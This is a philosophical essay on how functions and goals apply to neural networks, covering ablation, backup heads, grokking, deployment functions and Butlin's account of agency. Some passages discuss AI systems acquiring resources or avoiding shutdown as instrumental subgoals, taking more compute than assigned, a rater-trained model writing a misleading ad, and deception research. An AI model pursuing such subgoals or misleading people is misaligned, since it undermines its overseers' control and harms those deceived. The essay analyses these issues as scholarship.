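Even a causal role can be hard to identify. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, discusses experiments on the dentate gyrus, part of a mouse's hippocampus. Researchers labeled cells there that were active while a mouse explored a harmless place, then used light to activate those cells while the mouse learned to fear a different place. The mouse later froze in the harmless place, and the researchers concluded that the cells stored its memory of that place. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result. For example, the cells might store the memory, or they might only point to a memory stored elsewhere.

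Mace thinks that researchers do better when they design experiments to distinguish between a few candidate functions. In one such study, researchers switched off the dentate gyrus during either learning or recall. Neuroscientists cannot hold the rest of a brain circuit steady while they change one part, but researchers can do this in an artificial network because they can record and fix the output of every component.

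### When other components compensate

Holding the other components fixed matters because removing one may change what the others do. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main name mover heads together, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues also found that when they removed one attention layer from a model with seven billion parameters, a later layer often made up for part of the loss.

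A small drop in performance after a component is removed is therefore weak evidence that the component has no role. Cummins made a similar point about kidneys. A person can lose the left kidney and still remove waste from the blood, but removing waste was what the left kidney did.

In *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, Ko (2026) argues that common interpretability methods can miss a component's causal role because they don't search for its backups. He simulates a robot that moves toward a person 2 meters away at 1 meter per second. One component would apply the brakes, but a suppressor blocks it, and the robot comes within 0.3 meters of the person after 1.7 seconds. If the researcher switches off the suppressor, a third component, the drive, counteracts the braking. The robot only slows to half speed and still comes too close, after 3.3 seconds. If the researcher also keeps the drive idle,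 as it was in the original run, the robot stops in time.

Ko concludes that the suppressor did cause the failure, and assigns it a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the test had to change one component and hold one other fixed. With ten backups to hold fixed, the figure would be 1/11. His method could also show a name mover's role despite its backups. But holding backups fixed can put a network in a state it would never reach by itself, which makes the result harder to interpret. Ko also uses a toy example, and a large model has far too many components for researchers to test every combination.

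The backup heads play little or no role in how the intact model picks "Mary", but they help explain a different capacity, the model's ability to still pick "Mary" after damage. This does not settle whether training favored them for providing this protection.

### Where present roles and training history differ

In some networks, a component's present role and its training history point to the same function. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a clear example in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The trained network represented numbers as rotations around a circle, using five main frequencies, and added them by combining their rotations. Removing any of these frequencies made its answers worse, but removing any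 other frequency did not.

Nanda and colleagues also followed the network through training. It memorized the training pairs in about 1,400 steps but did badly on new ones. Over the next 8,000 steps, the rotation mechanism gradually formed. Weight decay then removed most of what remained of the memorized answers, and the network became accurate on new pairs too. The mechanism survived because it gave correct answers with smaller parameters than memorization needed, so giving correct answers is both the mechanism's causal role and its selected effect.

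Training rewarded correct answers only on the 30% of pairs the network saw. Millikan's derived functions could cover the remaining 70%, as they cover a bee's dance that indicates a new source of nectar.

Other components may have a role only on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a component learned to carry the indentation of one line of code over to the next. A user then invents a board game and indents one player's moves, and the component helps the model keep track of whose turn it is. Tracking turns is now a causal role of the component, but not a selected-effect function. If developers later train the model on many such games, it could become one.

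A component can also have a selected effect but no present role. Suppose training favored a component for translating French, and further training then made the rest of the network ignore its output. Translating French may still be the component's selected-effect function, at least until the selection is too far in the past, but the component no longer contributes to anything. If the component still works but the model never receives French text, the component keeps its causal role, because that role is relative to the model's capacity to translate French, which the model still has.

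A component can stay in use after the behavior it first supported disappears. In *Strategy Coopetition* (2025), Aaditya Singh and colleagues followed small networks that first learned to label images by using examples in the input, and later relied more on labels stored in their parameters. The two strategies shared some components, so those components kept a role after the first strategy faded. Someone who examined only the finished network could easily miss what those components had done earlier.

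Finally, some components or effects are by-products, like the redness of blood. Part of the compensation for missing heads seems to be an example. Many language models contain a normalization step that rescales a list of numbers to a standard overall size. In a simplified version, suppose that two heads contribute 3 and 4, and that the step divides both by √(3² + 4²), or 5. The results are 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. If researchers remove the first head, the step divides the remaining 4 by 4, so the total is 1 instead of 0.8. The rescaling has made up for a third of the loss, although the second head still contributes 4. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that this rescaling accounts for some of the compensation in real models. Developers include normalization to make training more stable, not to compensate for missing heads.

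In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko warns against assuming that each capacity was optimized separately. She is concerned with neuroscientists who train a network to do something people can do, such as recognize objects, and then use it as a model of the brain. Her example is a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time and wonders how it gives off heat. A radiator also gives off heat, but it would be a poor model of the bulb, whose wire and glass make sense only as a way to produce light. Similarly, brains did not evolve to play chess, so it would be surprising if they worked like a program built only for chess.

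The same warning applies to language models, which can have a capacity without containing a mechanism that training favored for it. Elber-Dorozko adds that some capacities are too specific or too broad to have their own history of optimization. Adding 36 and 59 is probably too specific, and being helpful too broad. Whether chess has such a history is less clear for a language model than for a brain, because the model's training text may have included many games. For Elber-Dorozko, a system's history is evidence about where to look for mechanisms, though it doesn't determine how the system works now.

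### Testing for selected effects

Doolittle and Brunet suggest three questions about a stretch of DNA that also apply to a component of a network. Does the component affect what the network does? Does it now help to lower the loss? Does it have its present form because it lowered the loss in the past? Researchers can answer the first question, and often the second, by ablating the component, but they need evidence about training to answer the third.

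Even if ablating a component greatly reduces performance, training may not have favored the component for its effect. Doolittle and Brunet describe a gene whose product protects a cell from a toxin. If the gene was already there when the toxin evolved, removing it now would be harmful, although selection never favored it for protecting the cell. Similarly, suppose that one component of a network adds 5 to every answer from the start, and that training makes another component subtract 5. Removing the first component would now make every answer wrong by 5, but its effect never improved the answers. Replacing its output with its average value, also 5, would change nothing, which would show that the component contributes no information.

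Checkpoints saved during training are one source of evidence about a network's past. At many points in training, Nanda and colleagues removed the five main frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss began to rise after the network had memorized those pairs, because the network was starting to depend on the rotation mechanism. Checkpoints can therefore show when an effect began to matter. But a by-product can grow at the same time as the mechanism that produces it, so timing alone cannot show which effect training favored.

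Intervening during training is a stronger test. Nanda and colleagues found that their network learned to answer new pairs only with weight decay or a similar pressure toward simplicity, which supports their explanation of why the rotation mechanism replaced memorization. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024), Singh and colleagues held chosen activations fixed throughout training to find which parts of a mechanism limited how quickly the rest formed. Researchers could test whether copying names maintains a head by blocking that effect while leaving the head's other effects in place. If the head then shrank under weight decay or changed into something else, copying names had probably been maintaining it.

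Researchers can also remove the data that would have rewarded an effect. Stephanie Chan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They trained networks to label handwritten characters and varied how often the same character appeared several times in one input. Such repetition rewards a network for using the earlier labels. Networks trained with more repetition became better at labeling new characters from examples in the input, while those trained with none did not learn to do this. This is good evidence about a capacity of the whole network. To connect that capacity to one component, researchers would have to train matching networks with and without the repetition and check whether the component forms only in the networks trained with it.

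A similar comparison can test the proposal that backup heads result from dropout, a technique that sets random activations to zero during training and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only reason that networks have backup heads. It may still strengthen them in models trained with it.

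## Functions that come from designers and users

The first zipper had the function of joining two edges of cloth as soon as it was made, although no earlier zipper had done so. The first striped zebra's stripes, by contrast, had no selected-effect function. Artiga notes in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that most philosophers accept this difference between new artifacts and new biological traits. The obvious explanation is that artifacts get their functions from what people want them to do. Neural networks are artifacts, so a chatbot may have the function of answering questions simply because people build it and use it for that.

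### What people intend an artifact to do

On the simplest intention-based account, a thing has the function F if someone designs, produces or uses it intending it to do F. This allows for malfunction, because a broken light bulb still has the function of giving light if its maker intended it to. The account also gives functions to things that could never perform them. An amulet made to protect against the evil eye has that function even though the evil eye does not exist.

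Intentions alone may not be enough, however. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks. The result is not a spacecraft, whatever the designer intended. De Ridder prefers a stricter theory that Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas published in 2004. It starts from a "use plan", a series of actions in which someone uses an artifact to reach a goal. Relative to such a plan, a person can justifiably say that an artifact has the function F if and only if:

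- the person believes that the artifact can do F, and that this ability would be part of the reason for the plan's success,
- the person can justify both beliefs, for example by testing the artifact or trusting an expert, and
- the people who developed the plan intentionally selected the artifact for its ability to do F, and communicated the plan to others.

De Ridder relaxes the first condition to allow for known faults. Suppose someone removes the microphone from a phone. Once the owner finds out, she no longer believes that the phone can transmit her voice, but she can still justifiably believe that it should.

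A chatbot as a whole can easily meet these conditions. Its developers test whether it can answer questions, release it partly because it can, and tell customers so. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT has the function of producing true and relevant sentences because its designers intended it to produce them, even though no part of the program resembles a definition of truth. On this view, a false answer is a failure even if it was the most probable continuation of the text.

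### Purposes from outside and from within

A purpose is extrinsic if people give it to a thing, and intrinsic if the thing has it by its own nature. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains the distinction with Aristotle's examples. Plants feed themselves and reproduce by nature. A bed is for sleeping on only because carpenters and sleepers give it that purpose, whereas a wooden bed's tendency to burn comes from the wood itself.

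The same thing can have both a biological function and a function that people give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes the anthropologist Dan Sperber's example of seedless grapes. Growers want fruit that people like to eat, and the fruit's appeal also benefits the vine because it leads people to propagate more vines like it.

Fourie argues that advanced AI systems, like a bed, have extrinsic purposes, because those purposes come from training, deployment and the institutions around the systems, however complicated their inner workings are. But a system can pursue a purpose that came from outside, as a heat-seeking missile pursues a target that people chose. An AI system whose purposes are extrinsic could therefore still have goals.

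### Parts that nobody designed

Intentions less clearly give functions to the parts of a network. A clockmaker who installs a spring knows what it will do. The engineers who build a language model decide how many attention heads it will have, but training determines what each head does. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argued in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024) that components of opaque networks lack functions derived from intentions because engineers do not have the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

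Houkes and Vermaas's conditions show why beliefs matter. Nobody believed that particular heads in GPT-2 small copied names until researchers traced how the model completes the sentence about Mary and John. The researchers then had that belief, but the designers still had not selected those heads for copying names. If engineers later made a smaller version of the model and kept those heads because they copy names, the heads would seem to have an intended function. Hurshman's argument is therefore strongest for components that nobody understands yet.

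The conference paper replies that intentions about a whole system can give functions to its parts, even if nobody knows what the parts do. It calls these "deployment functions" and defines them at two levels:

- An AI system has the deployment function G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
- A component has the deployment function F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

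The paper's main example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in the concrete form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the structures helped it survive. According to the paper, the minerals therefore had the function of forming these structures.

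The example shows that a part can serve people's purposes without their knowledge, though it doesn't show that the Romans intended the minerals to do anything. Baking suggests that serving a purpose in this way is enough for a part to have a function. People made bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast produces the gas that makes dough rise, and it would be odd to say that yeast had no function in the dough until scientists discovered this.

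### Malfunction without a blueprint

The paper argues that deployment functions, unlike causal-role functions, allow for malfunction. A chatbot deployed to answer questions is supposed to answer them correctly, so a component that fails to make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning. But under the paper's definition, a component has the function F only if it contributes by doing F. Read literally, this means that a component that cannot do F does not have that function, a problem Cummins's account also has.

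The word "characteristic" can solve the problem in some cases. If a component usually copies the right name, it malfunctions when it copies the wrong one. If a hardware fault corrupts one copy of a model, engineers can compare the damaged component with the same component in other copies. But further training could make a component useless in every copy of the new version. Calling this a malfunction because the component used to contribute would make its function depend on its history, which the paper's account was meant to avoid. The phone does not raise this problem because its designers included the microphone for a known purpose, whereas no plan specifies what each component of a network should do.

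Judging whether a whole system fulfills its function is easier, because it doesn't require studying the components. A driver whose car won't start knows that it has failed without opening the hood. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) therefore goes too far in holding that researchers must break a network into components to make this judgment. De Ridder distinguishes what an artifact is for from how it works. Researchers need to study the components to explain how the artifact works, or to find out which component caused a failure.

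### Conflicting users

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to write malicious software, and a criminal tries to use it to write some. A component that triggers refusals serves the developer's purpose and obstructs the criminal's. The definition of a deployment function includes designers, deployers and users without ranking them, so the model has both the function of refusing to write malicious software and the function of writing it, and must fail at one.

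This is not a contradiction if functions are relative to people's purposes, as Houkes and Vermaas take them to be relative to use plans. But then the claim that a component is malfunctioning is weaker, because it means only that the component fails to serve a particular person's purpose. Davies took a similar view of defective hearts.

One could instead give some purposes priority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intention-based accounts generally have trouble distinguishing an artifact's proper function from improvised uses. A plate is for holding food, even if someone puts a potted plant on it. De Ridder suggests basing the distinction on the fact that designers tell people what an artifact is for, and laws and customs entitle buyers to rely on this. A use that people invent later can also become a proper function, but only once it is widespread and standard. By this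 test, a customer can complain if a chatbot fails to do what the company promised, but a criminal has no such complaint if it fails to help with a crime.

### A new use overnight

Suppose a hospital stops using a model to summarize medical records, and a hotel starts using the same parameters to write descriptions of its rooms. A component that tracks drug doses loses its deployment function, although nothing inside the model has changed. If training gave the component a selected-effect function, it still has that one. A component that tracks the word "not" keeps its deployment function because both jobs require tracking that word.

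It isn't strange for a tool's function to change when people find a new use for it. But the conference paper uses deployment functions to explain what a network's internal states represent. It seems to follow that at midnight a state stopped representing doses, even though it would respond to a mention of a dose just as before. Defenders of this account could accept that result, as Millikan accepts that Swampman's heart has no function.

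They could also say that a new use changes a function only once that use is established. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which treats law as an artifact, describes a view on which use can change an artifact's proper function over time. On the first morning at the hotel, the component would then still have the function it had at the hospital. But a component's function would again depend partly on the past, through how people had used the model rather than how it was trained.

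Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that two AI systems are the same only if they have the same "techno-function", the technical capability that people designed them to provide, and meet the same standards of trustworthiness to a compatible degree. On this account, if the hospital and the hotel each built a service around the model, these would be two systems that share parameters, and neither would have changed its function overnight. A researcher studying the shared parameters would still have to specify which system's purposes matter.

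### One model and three standards of failure

Suppose a company trains a model on human ratings. The company intends the model to be helpful, which it takes to include not misleading anyone. The raters prefer long, lively answers and rarely check facts. An advertiser then asks the model to write an ad for a blender that crushes ice in ten seconds but overheats after two minutes. The table compares three possible drafts.

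| Draft | Effect that training rewarded | Company's intention | Advertiser's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lively page claiming that the blender can crush ice all day | Success: raters would score it highly | Failure: it misleads customers | Success: it sells blenders |
| A lively page explaining when to let the motor cool | Success: raters would score it highly | Success: it is accurate and useful | Failure: few people read it |
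| The slogan "Ice in ten seconds" | Failure: raters would find it too short | Success: it is accurate and useful | Success: it sells blenders |

A causal-role account can explain how the model produces each draft, but by itself it does not count any of them as a failure.

The standard a draft fails also suggests what to change. If the model writes the false page, it may have no broken component to repair, because training favored this kind of answer. The company would have to change the ratings or train the model further. If the model writes the page about the motor, the advertiser may only need to ask for something shorter. The slogan fails only the raters' standard, which is a reason to doubt that their ratings measure what the company wants.

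The company's intention settles these cases only because it is fairly specific. If the company had intended the model to be "helpful" without deciding whom it should help, the false page might count as a success for the advertiser and a failure for the customers.

### Subgoals that nobody intended

AI safety researchers use "instrumental goals" to mean subgoals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that would help a system achieve many different ends. Fourie argues that these subgoals can follow from the ends people impose on a system, and that they are not malfunctions even if nobody intended them.

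The argument relies on what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning what must be true to achieve a given end. If a carpenter wants to make a bed, the wood has to form a stable, roughly horizontal surface, even though wood has no natural connection with sleep. Similarly, if training rewards long-term planning and people deploy the system where resources are limited, the system may need to acquire resources to do its task, although no designer specified this.

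Fourie thinks that other subgoals arise by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays a debt. In an AI system, the training data, a user's request and an infrastructure limitation might combine to produce behavior that nobody foresaw. Fourie concludes that developers cannot eliminate instrumental goals as they would a software bug, and should manage them instead.

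The argument explains why an unintended subgoal doesn't have to come from a broken part. But something can be necessary for an end without being a subgoal. For example, a bed needs a floor under it but does nothing to get one. A system has acquiring resources as a subgoal only if it acts in ways that tend to secure them, which depends on how it responds to a shortage. Acquiring resources is also often unnecessary, because a system may be able to finish its task with what it has, even if more would help.

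Whether the subgoal is a failure depends on whose ends we judge it by. Fourie accepts that people can impose conflicting ends on a system, and that an artifact can malfunction by the standard of what someone intended while still operating according to its structure. If developers intend a model to complete tasks using only the computing power they assign it, taking more is a failure by their standard, even if it helps complete the task.

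Developers may be able to eliminate such subgoals, not just manage them, even if they aren't malfunctions. A chair with too narrow a base may tip over although no part of it is malfunctioning, and a carpenter can still fix the design. Fourie suggests shortening the period over which a system plans, so that it has less need for extra resources. If this removed the need completely for some tasks, it could eliminate the subgoal for those tasks.

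## When a whole system has a goal

A heart can succeed or fail at pumping blood, but it does not pursue a goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) contrasts hearts with glaciers, which cannot fail because there is no correct way for a glacier to move. He concludes that having a goal requires a standard of success, but that such a standard is not enough. Butlin calls a system with goals an agent, and he looks for the further requirement in how the system came to behave as it does.

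### Dretske's account

Butlin starts from the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behavior governed by thought. According to Dretske, a system acts when an internal state causes its behavior and three conditions hold:

- The internal state goes together with some feature of the surroundings.
- The system has learned to behave in this way when it is in that state.
- It learned this partly because the state goes together with that feature.

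Suppose a bird pecks at many things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and learning connects this state to pecking. If the state had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would have brought no food and the connection would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

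The learning requirement excludes thermostats, because a designer connected the sensor to the heater. It also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. Something in the plant must track the season, but the plant never learned to respond to it. Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it is unclear why learning can create the right connection when evolution and design cannot. One possible answer is that a learning system depends less on what its designers knew. Butlin accepts the requirement without fully defending it, and some of his verdicts depend on it.

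He objects that Dretske's three conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it develops a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and gradient descent connects that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, although it only labels one picture after another. One could accept AlexNet as a very simple agent, but then having a goal would amount to little more than having a learned function.

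### How credit reaches an unrewarded step

AlexNet's training differs from reinforcement learning in two ways that Butlin thinks are important. The feedback gives the correct output for each picture, and AlexNet's output doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a reward, and each action affects the situation that follows, so the best action may be one that brings no immediate reward but leads to more reward later.

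Temporal-difference learning is a common way to discover such actions. The program keeps an estimate, called a value, of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every action it calculates an error:

error = reward + discount × value of the best next action − value of the action just taken

The discount is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The program then changes the value of the action by a fraction of the error.

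Suppose a program is learning a short game. In the first room it can take a coin, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or pick up a key, which earns nothing. The key opens a chest in the second room, which earns 10 points and ends the game. All values start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and the program adds half of each error to the value.

The first time the program picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0, so the key's value stays at 0. Opening the chest then gives an error of 10, and the chest's value rises to 5. The second time, the error for picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, and the key's value rises to 2.25, which is already more than the coin's value can ever be. Over many games, the chest's value approaches 10 and the key's approaches 9, although picking up the key never earns a point. In 2015, a network called DQN used a version of this method to reach human-level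 scores on Atari video games.

### Butlin's condition

Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if:

- at least some of its outputs depend on its inputs because of a process that involves learning, and
- this process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, it uses information about how outputs lead from one input to another, and it functions to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode, such as a game.

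The program in the example meets this condition. It picks up the key because doing so leads to the chest. Butlin argues that explaining its behavior this way means attributing a goal to the whole program rather than a function to one of its parts.

A system can meet the condition without representing the future. In a method called Monte Carlo control, a program plays many complete games, records the total reward that followed each action, and increasingly chooses the actions with the highest averages. It never predicts that taking the key will lead to the chest, but taking the key has a high average because it does lead there. Butlin counts this program as an agent.

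He generally excludes programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because playing a machine does not change the situation the program faces next. This exclusion is debatable. A good program sometimes plays a machine that looks worse, because the result may improve its later choices and so bring more reward, even though the machines stay the same.

### Copies, frozen systems and planners

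Suppose engineers record what the trained game program does in every situation, then use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The copy also picks up the key, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. Its training only compared its outputs with the recorded ones, so the key's usefulness explains the copy's behavior only indirectly, by explaining why the original program picked up the key.

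In contrast, a program that learned by reinforcement is still an agent after engineers freeze its parameters, because past learning still explains its outputs. The frozen program and the copy could have identical parameters, and then on Nagel's analysis either both would have a goal or neither would. Butlin accepts that agency depends on history, and that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

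The difference doesn't help predict what the two systems will do, but it can affect what counts as a failure. If the recording wrongly shows the program leaving the key behind, a copy that leaves it behind has succeeded by the standard of its own training, though the original would have failed by doing the same.

Butlin also excludes a planning program that searches for the best moves using a model of the game supplied by programmers, because the program has learned nothing. This is his least convincing verdict, since the planner picks up the key because it calculates that the key leads to the chest, while the Monte Carlo program, which he counts as an agent, makes no such calculation. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to model what would result from one's actions, which seems to include the planner.

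Butlin objects that accounts of agency based on reasoning in the moment have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither reasons much before producing an output. This is a good argument that agency doesn't require such reasoning, but it leaves open whether reasoning without learning is enough.

### Language models before and after reinforcement

In 2022, Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. The training text is fixed, so a model's predictions don't affect its next input. When people use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but the model didn't learn to exploit this in training. The online essay *instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly argues that a pure predictor has no apparent incentive to learn useful steps that span more than one prediction.

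On this view, looking ahead does not by itself make a model an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for a rhyming word before it writes the line that leads to it. Butlin had accepted in 2022 that a model might consider which words could come later, but he argued that this would not be agency if it served only to predict the next word. The rhyming result doesn't show what training on prediction alone can produce, because developers had trained Claude further after that stage.

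Training a network to predict can also produce a system that learns from rewards. In a method called algorithm distillation, researchers train a network to predict the actions in records of another system's learning. Butlin notes in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that the network can then link rewards in its input to earlier observations and actions, and adjust its later actions accordingly. Unlike a network that only copies finished behavior, this one has learned to imitate the other system's learning process.

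Butlin's later paper on language agents takes account of learning within a conversation. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he now treats a chatbot without fine-tuning as a borderline case of agency, depending on how systematic this learning is. He counts chatbots trained by reinforcement from human ratings as agents. Their early words affect their later ones, so they can learn to choose words for the sake of the whole reply. He qualifies this because each reward is for the reply to a single prompt, so the training doesn't teach them to steer a conversation over several turns.

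Training on long tasks removes this limitation. For example, a model edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. The reward may come only at the end. The model's outputs affect its later inputs throughout training, and a good result makes the steps that led to it more likely. This resembles Monte Carlo control, so a model trained this way meets Butlin's 2022 condition.

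Experiments support the idea that such training changes how models make decisions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on a simplified tool-use task. The model chose much like an ideal planner that considers the rest of the task when it was rewarded for the final outcome, but much like a rule that looks only one step ahead when it was rewarded for each step separately. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) gave earlier evidence that reinforcement from human ratings makes models do more than predict. It found that models trained this way predicted text worse than the models they came from, even after further training on prediction.

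It is harder to say which goal such a model has. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a model whose task in a simulated household was changed to putting two cellphones in a safe. The model restated the new task correctly but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the original task had required. In most settings tested, models repeated such outdated actions more often later in training.

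Butlin's condition can still count putting the phone in the drawer as an action, because the model learned to do it for its usefulness in past episodes. He says his account isn't meant to distinguish goal-directed behavior from habit, so meeting his condition doesn't show that a model will pursue the task in its prompt. Whether a trained system wants reward is a separate question. Behavior alone may not identify the goal either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a model may fail because it has the wrong objective, misunderstands its situation or cannot plan, and that these failures can look alike from outside.

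### Defining functions by goals

Butlin explains goals partly in terms of functions, since his condition requires a process that "functions to promote" feedback. Goal-contribution accounts instead explain functions in terms of goals. Boorse proposed in 1977 that a trait's function is its contribution to a goal of a goal-directed system, an idea close to Tugby's. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, object that goal-directedness seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's traits to have functions. They defend Corey Maley and Piccinini's 2017 version, in which a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others.

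This version handles several hard cases well. Like Tugby's view, it lets a useful new trait have a function immediately. A headache might save someone's life by sending her to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office, but that is not a function of headaches, because they do not regularly save people from bombs. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because hearts in general contribute to survival by pumping. Slower digestion during hard exercise is not a malfunction, because the muscles need the blood more then.

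The definition is circular if identifying the goals requires knowing the functions. Dong and Piccinini describe the goals as those that populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing. Survival and reproduction avoid the circularity, because biologists can define them without mentioning functions. But Dong and Piccinini describe development as growing into a "fully functional organism", which assumes the notion they want to explain. They could say "an organism able to survive and reproduce" instead. Helping others fits their description of the goals less well, because many populations could continue existing without helping members of other species.

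These biological goals also differ from goals in Butlin's sense. An oak has survival as a biological goal, although it has learned nothing and Butlin would not call it an agent.

Butlin's account would be circular with this definition of function. A model would have a goal because its learning process had the function of promoting reward, and the process would have that function because it contributed to the model's goal. Butlin avoids the circle by tracing the function of learning to natural selection in animals and to engineers' intentions in machines. Those intentions also depend on goals, but the goals are the engineers' own and come from learning that natural selection shaped.

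The account is therefore not circular, but it needs an independent account of function, such as the selected-effect one. Butlin could drop this requirement by saying only that the process tends to increase reward. But then a process that increased some signal by accident could create a goal, much as Wright's formula gives the gas leak a function.

### The animats

If engineers choose the reward, the resulting goal might belong only to them. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) raises a similar question about animats, simulated creatures with tiny evolved brains. Each animat had up to two sensors, two motors and four elements in between. Blocks fell toward it one at a time, and it could move left or right to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its fitness was the number of blocks it handled correctly. The experimenters ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations,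 and 13 populations produced animats that never made a mistake.

The sentence "It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes these animats' behavior perfectly. Albantakis argued that it may describe only the experimenters' selection rule, and that a goal of the animat's own would have to depend on the causal structure of its brain. In some of the perfect animats, signals passed in one direction from sensors to motors. In 6 of the 13 populations, the brains had feedback connections. Albantakis regarded elements that affect one another through such connections as an integrated whole with its own boundary, and a one-way brain as a series of switches that an observer groups together. She thought even the integrated brains were far too simple to have goals of their own.

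One-way and integrated brains solved the same task equally well. Albantakis accepted that a one-way network with enough elements could in principle perform any task, so behavior alone could never show that a goal was the system's own. But in harder tasks that required more memory, evolution favored integrated brains, which need fewer elements and connections. Her argument draws on integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness, and is more useful for judging whether a goal matters to a system than whether the system pursues one.

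Butlin's condition excludes both kinds of animat for a different reason. Although an animat's movements affect what its sensors detect next, and its fitness depends on a long series of movements, no individual animat learned anything. Only the population changed, over the generations. An animat with the same brain could count as an agent if it had acquired its connections by reinforcement during its own life. Dennett's question about why learning should be necessary is hard to answer in this case.

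The animats' behavior was nevertheless independent of the experimenters in one respect. If the experimenters had deleted the selection rule or started to prefer large blocks, the existing animats would have kept catching small ones. A goal that a prompt gives a language model is less independent, because a different prompt can replace it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behavior driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. A model can deceive without such an objective if a prompt gives it a reason to. The paper reports no existing experiment that establishes agency from deceptive behavior.

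Researchers could compare a model's behavior under many prompts, including some that oppose the suspected objective. An objective that persisted would not depend on a particular instruction, though it could still come from training. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) set a stricter standard, requiring that an agent's goals also depend on what that individual has learned and achieved over time. They say single-celled organisms don't meet it, because their responses seem to depend only on the kind of organism they are. A goal that training gives to every copy of a model would fail for the same reason, unless each copy's later experience could change it.

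## Functions as contributions to self-maintenance

A heart pumps blood to every organ in the body, including itself. If the pumping stopped, the heart muscle would soon die, so the pumping is part of the reason the heart still exists. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) propose that a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part.

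They object that the selected-effect account makes a trait's function independent of what the trait does now. Their own account bases functions on present contributions, as Cummins's does, but it also explains why the trait is there. Pumping is what the heart contributes now and part of why the heart is there, so the heart also fits Wright's formula.

### Constraints and closure

The account relies on a distinction between the things a process changes and its constraints, which are structures that channel the process and stay unchanged on the relevant time scale. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction that uses up the starting molecules but leaves the enzyme intact. An artery directs the flow of blood, which leaves the artery's walls unchanged over a minute but may stiffen them over decades.

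What counts as a constraint also depends on which process a biologist is studying. In *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, Rider (2024) gives the example of a red blood cell, which constrains the reactions inside it but is part of the flow that the arteries channel.

One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that helps to produce or maintain the first. A set of constraints has closure if each depends on at least one other in the set and helps to maintain at least one other. In 1991, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen similarly defined an organism as a system that produces everything that plays the role of an enzyme in it. An organism with closure still needs energy and matter from outside, as Montévil and Mossio (2015) emphasize in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, so an animal has to eat and breathe.

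The heart, blood vessels and lungs of a mammal form a simple loop:

heart → blood vessels → lungs → heart

Each arrow means "helps to maintain". The heart pumps the blood that feeds the cells in the vessel walls. The vessels carry nutrients to the lung tissue. The lungs add oxygen to the blood, and the heart muscle needs that oxygen to keep beating. The full network has many more arrows, since all three also depend on organs such as the gut and the kidneys.

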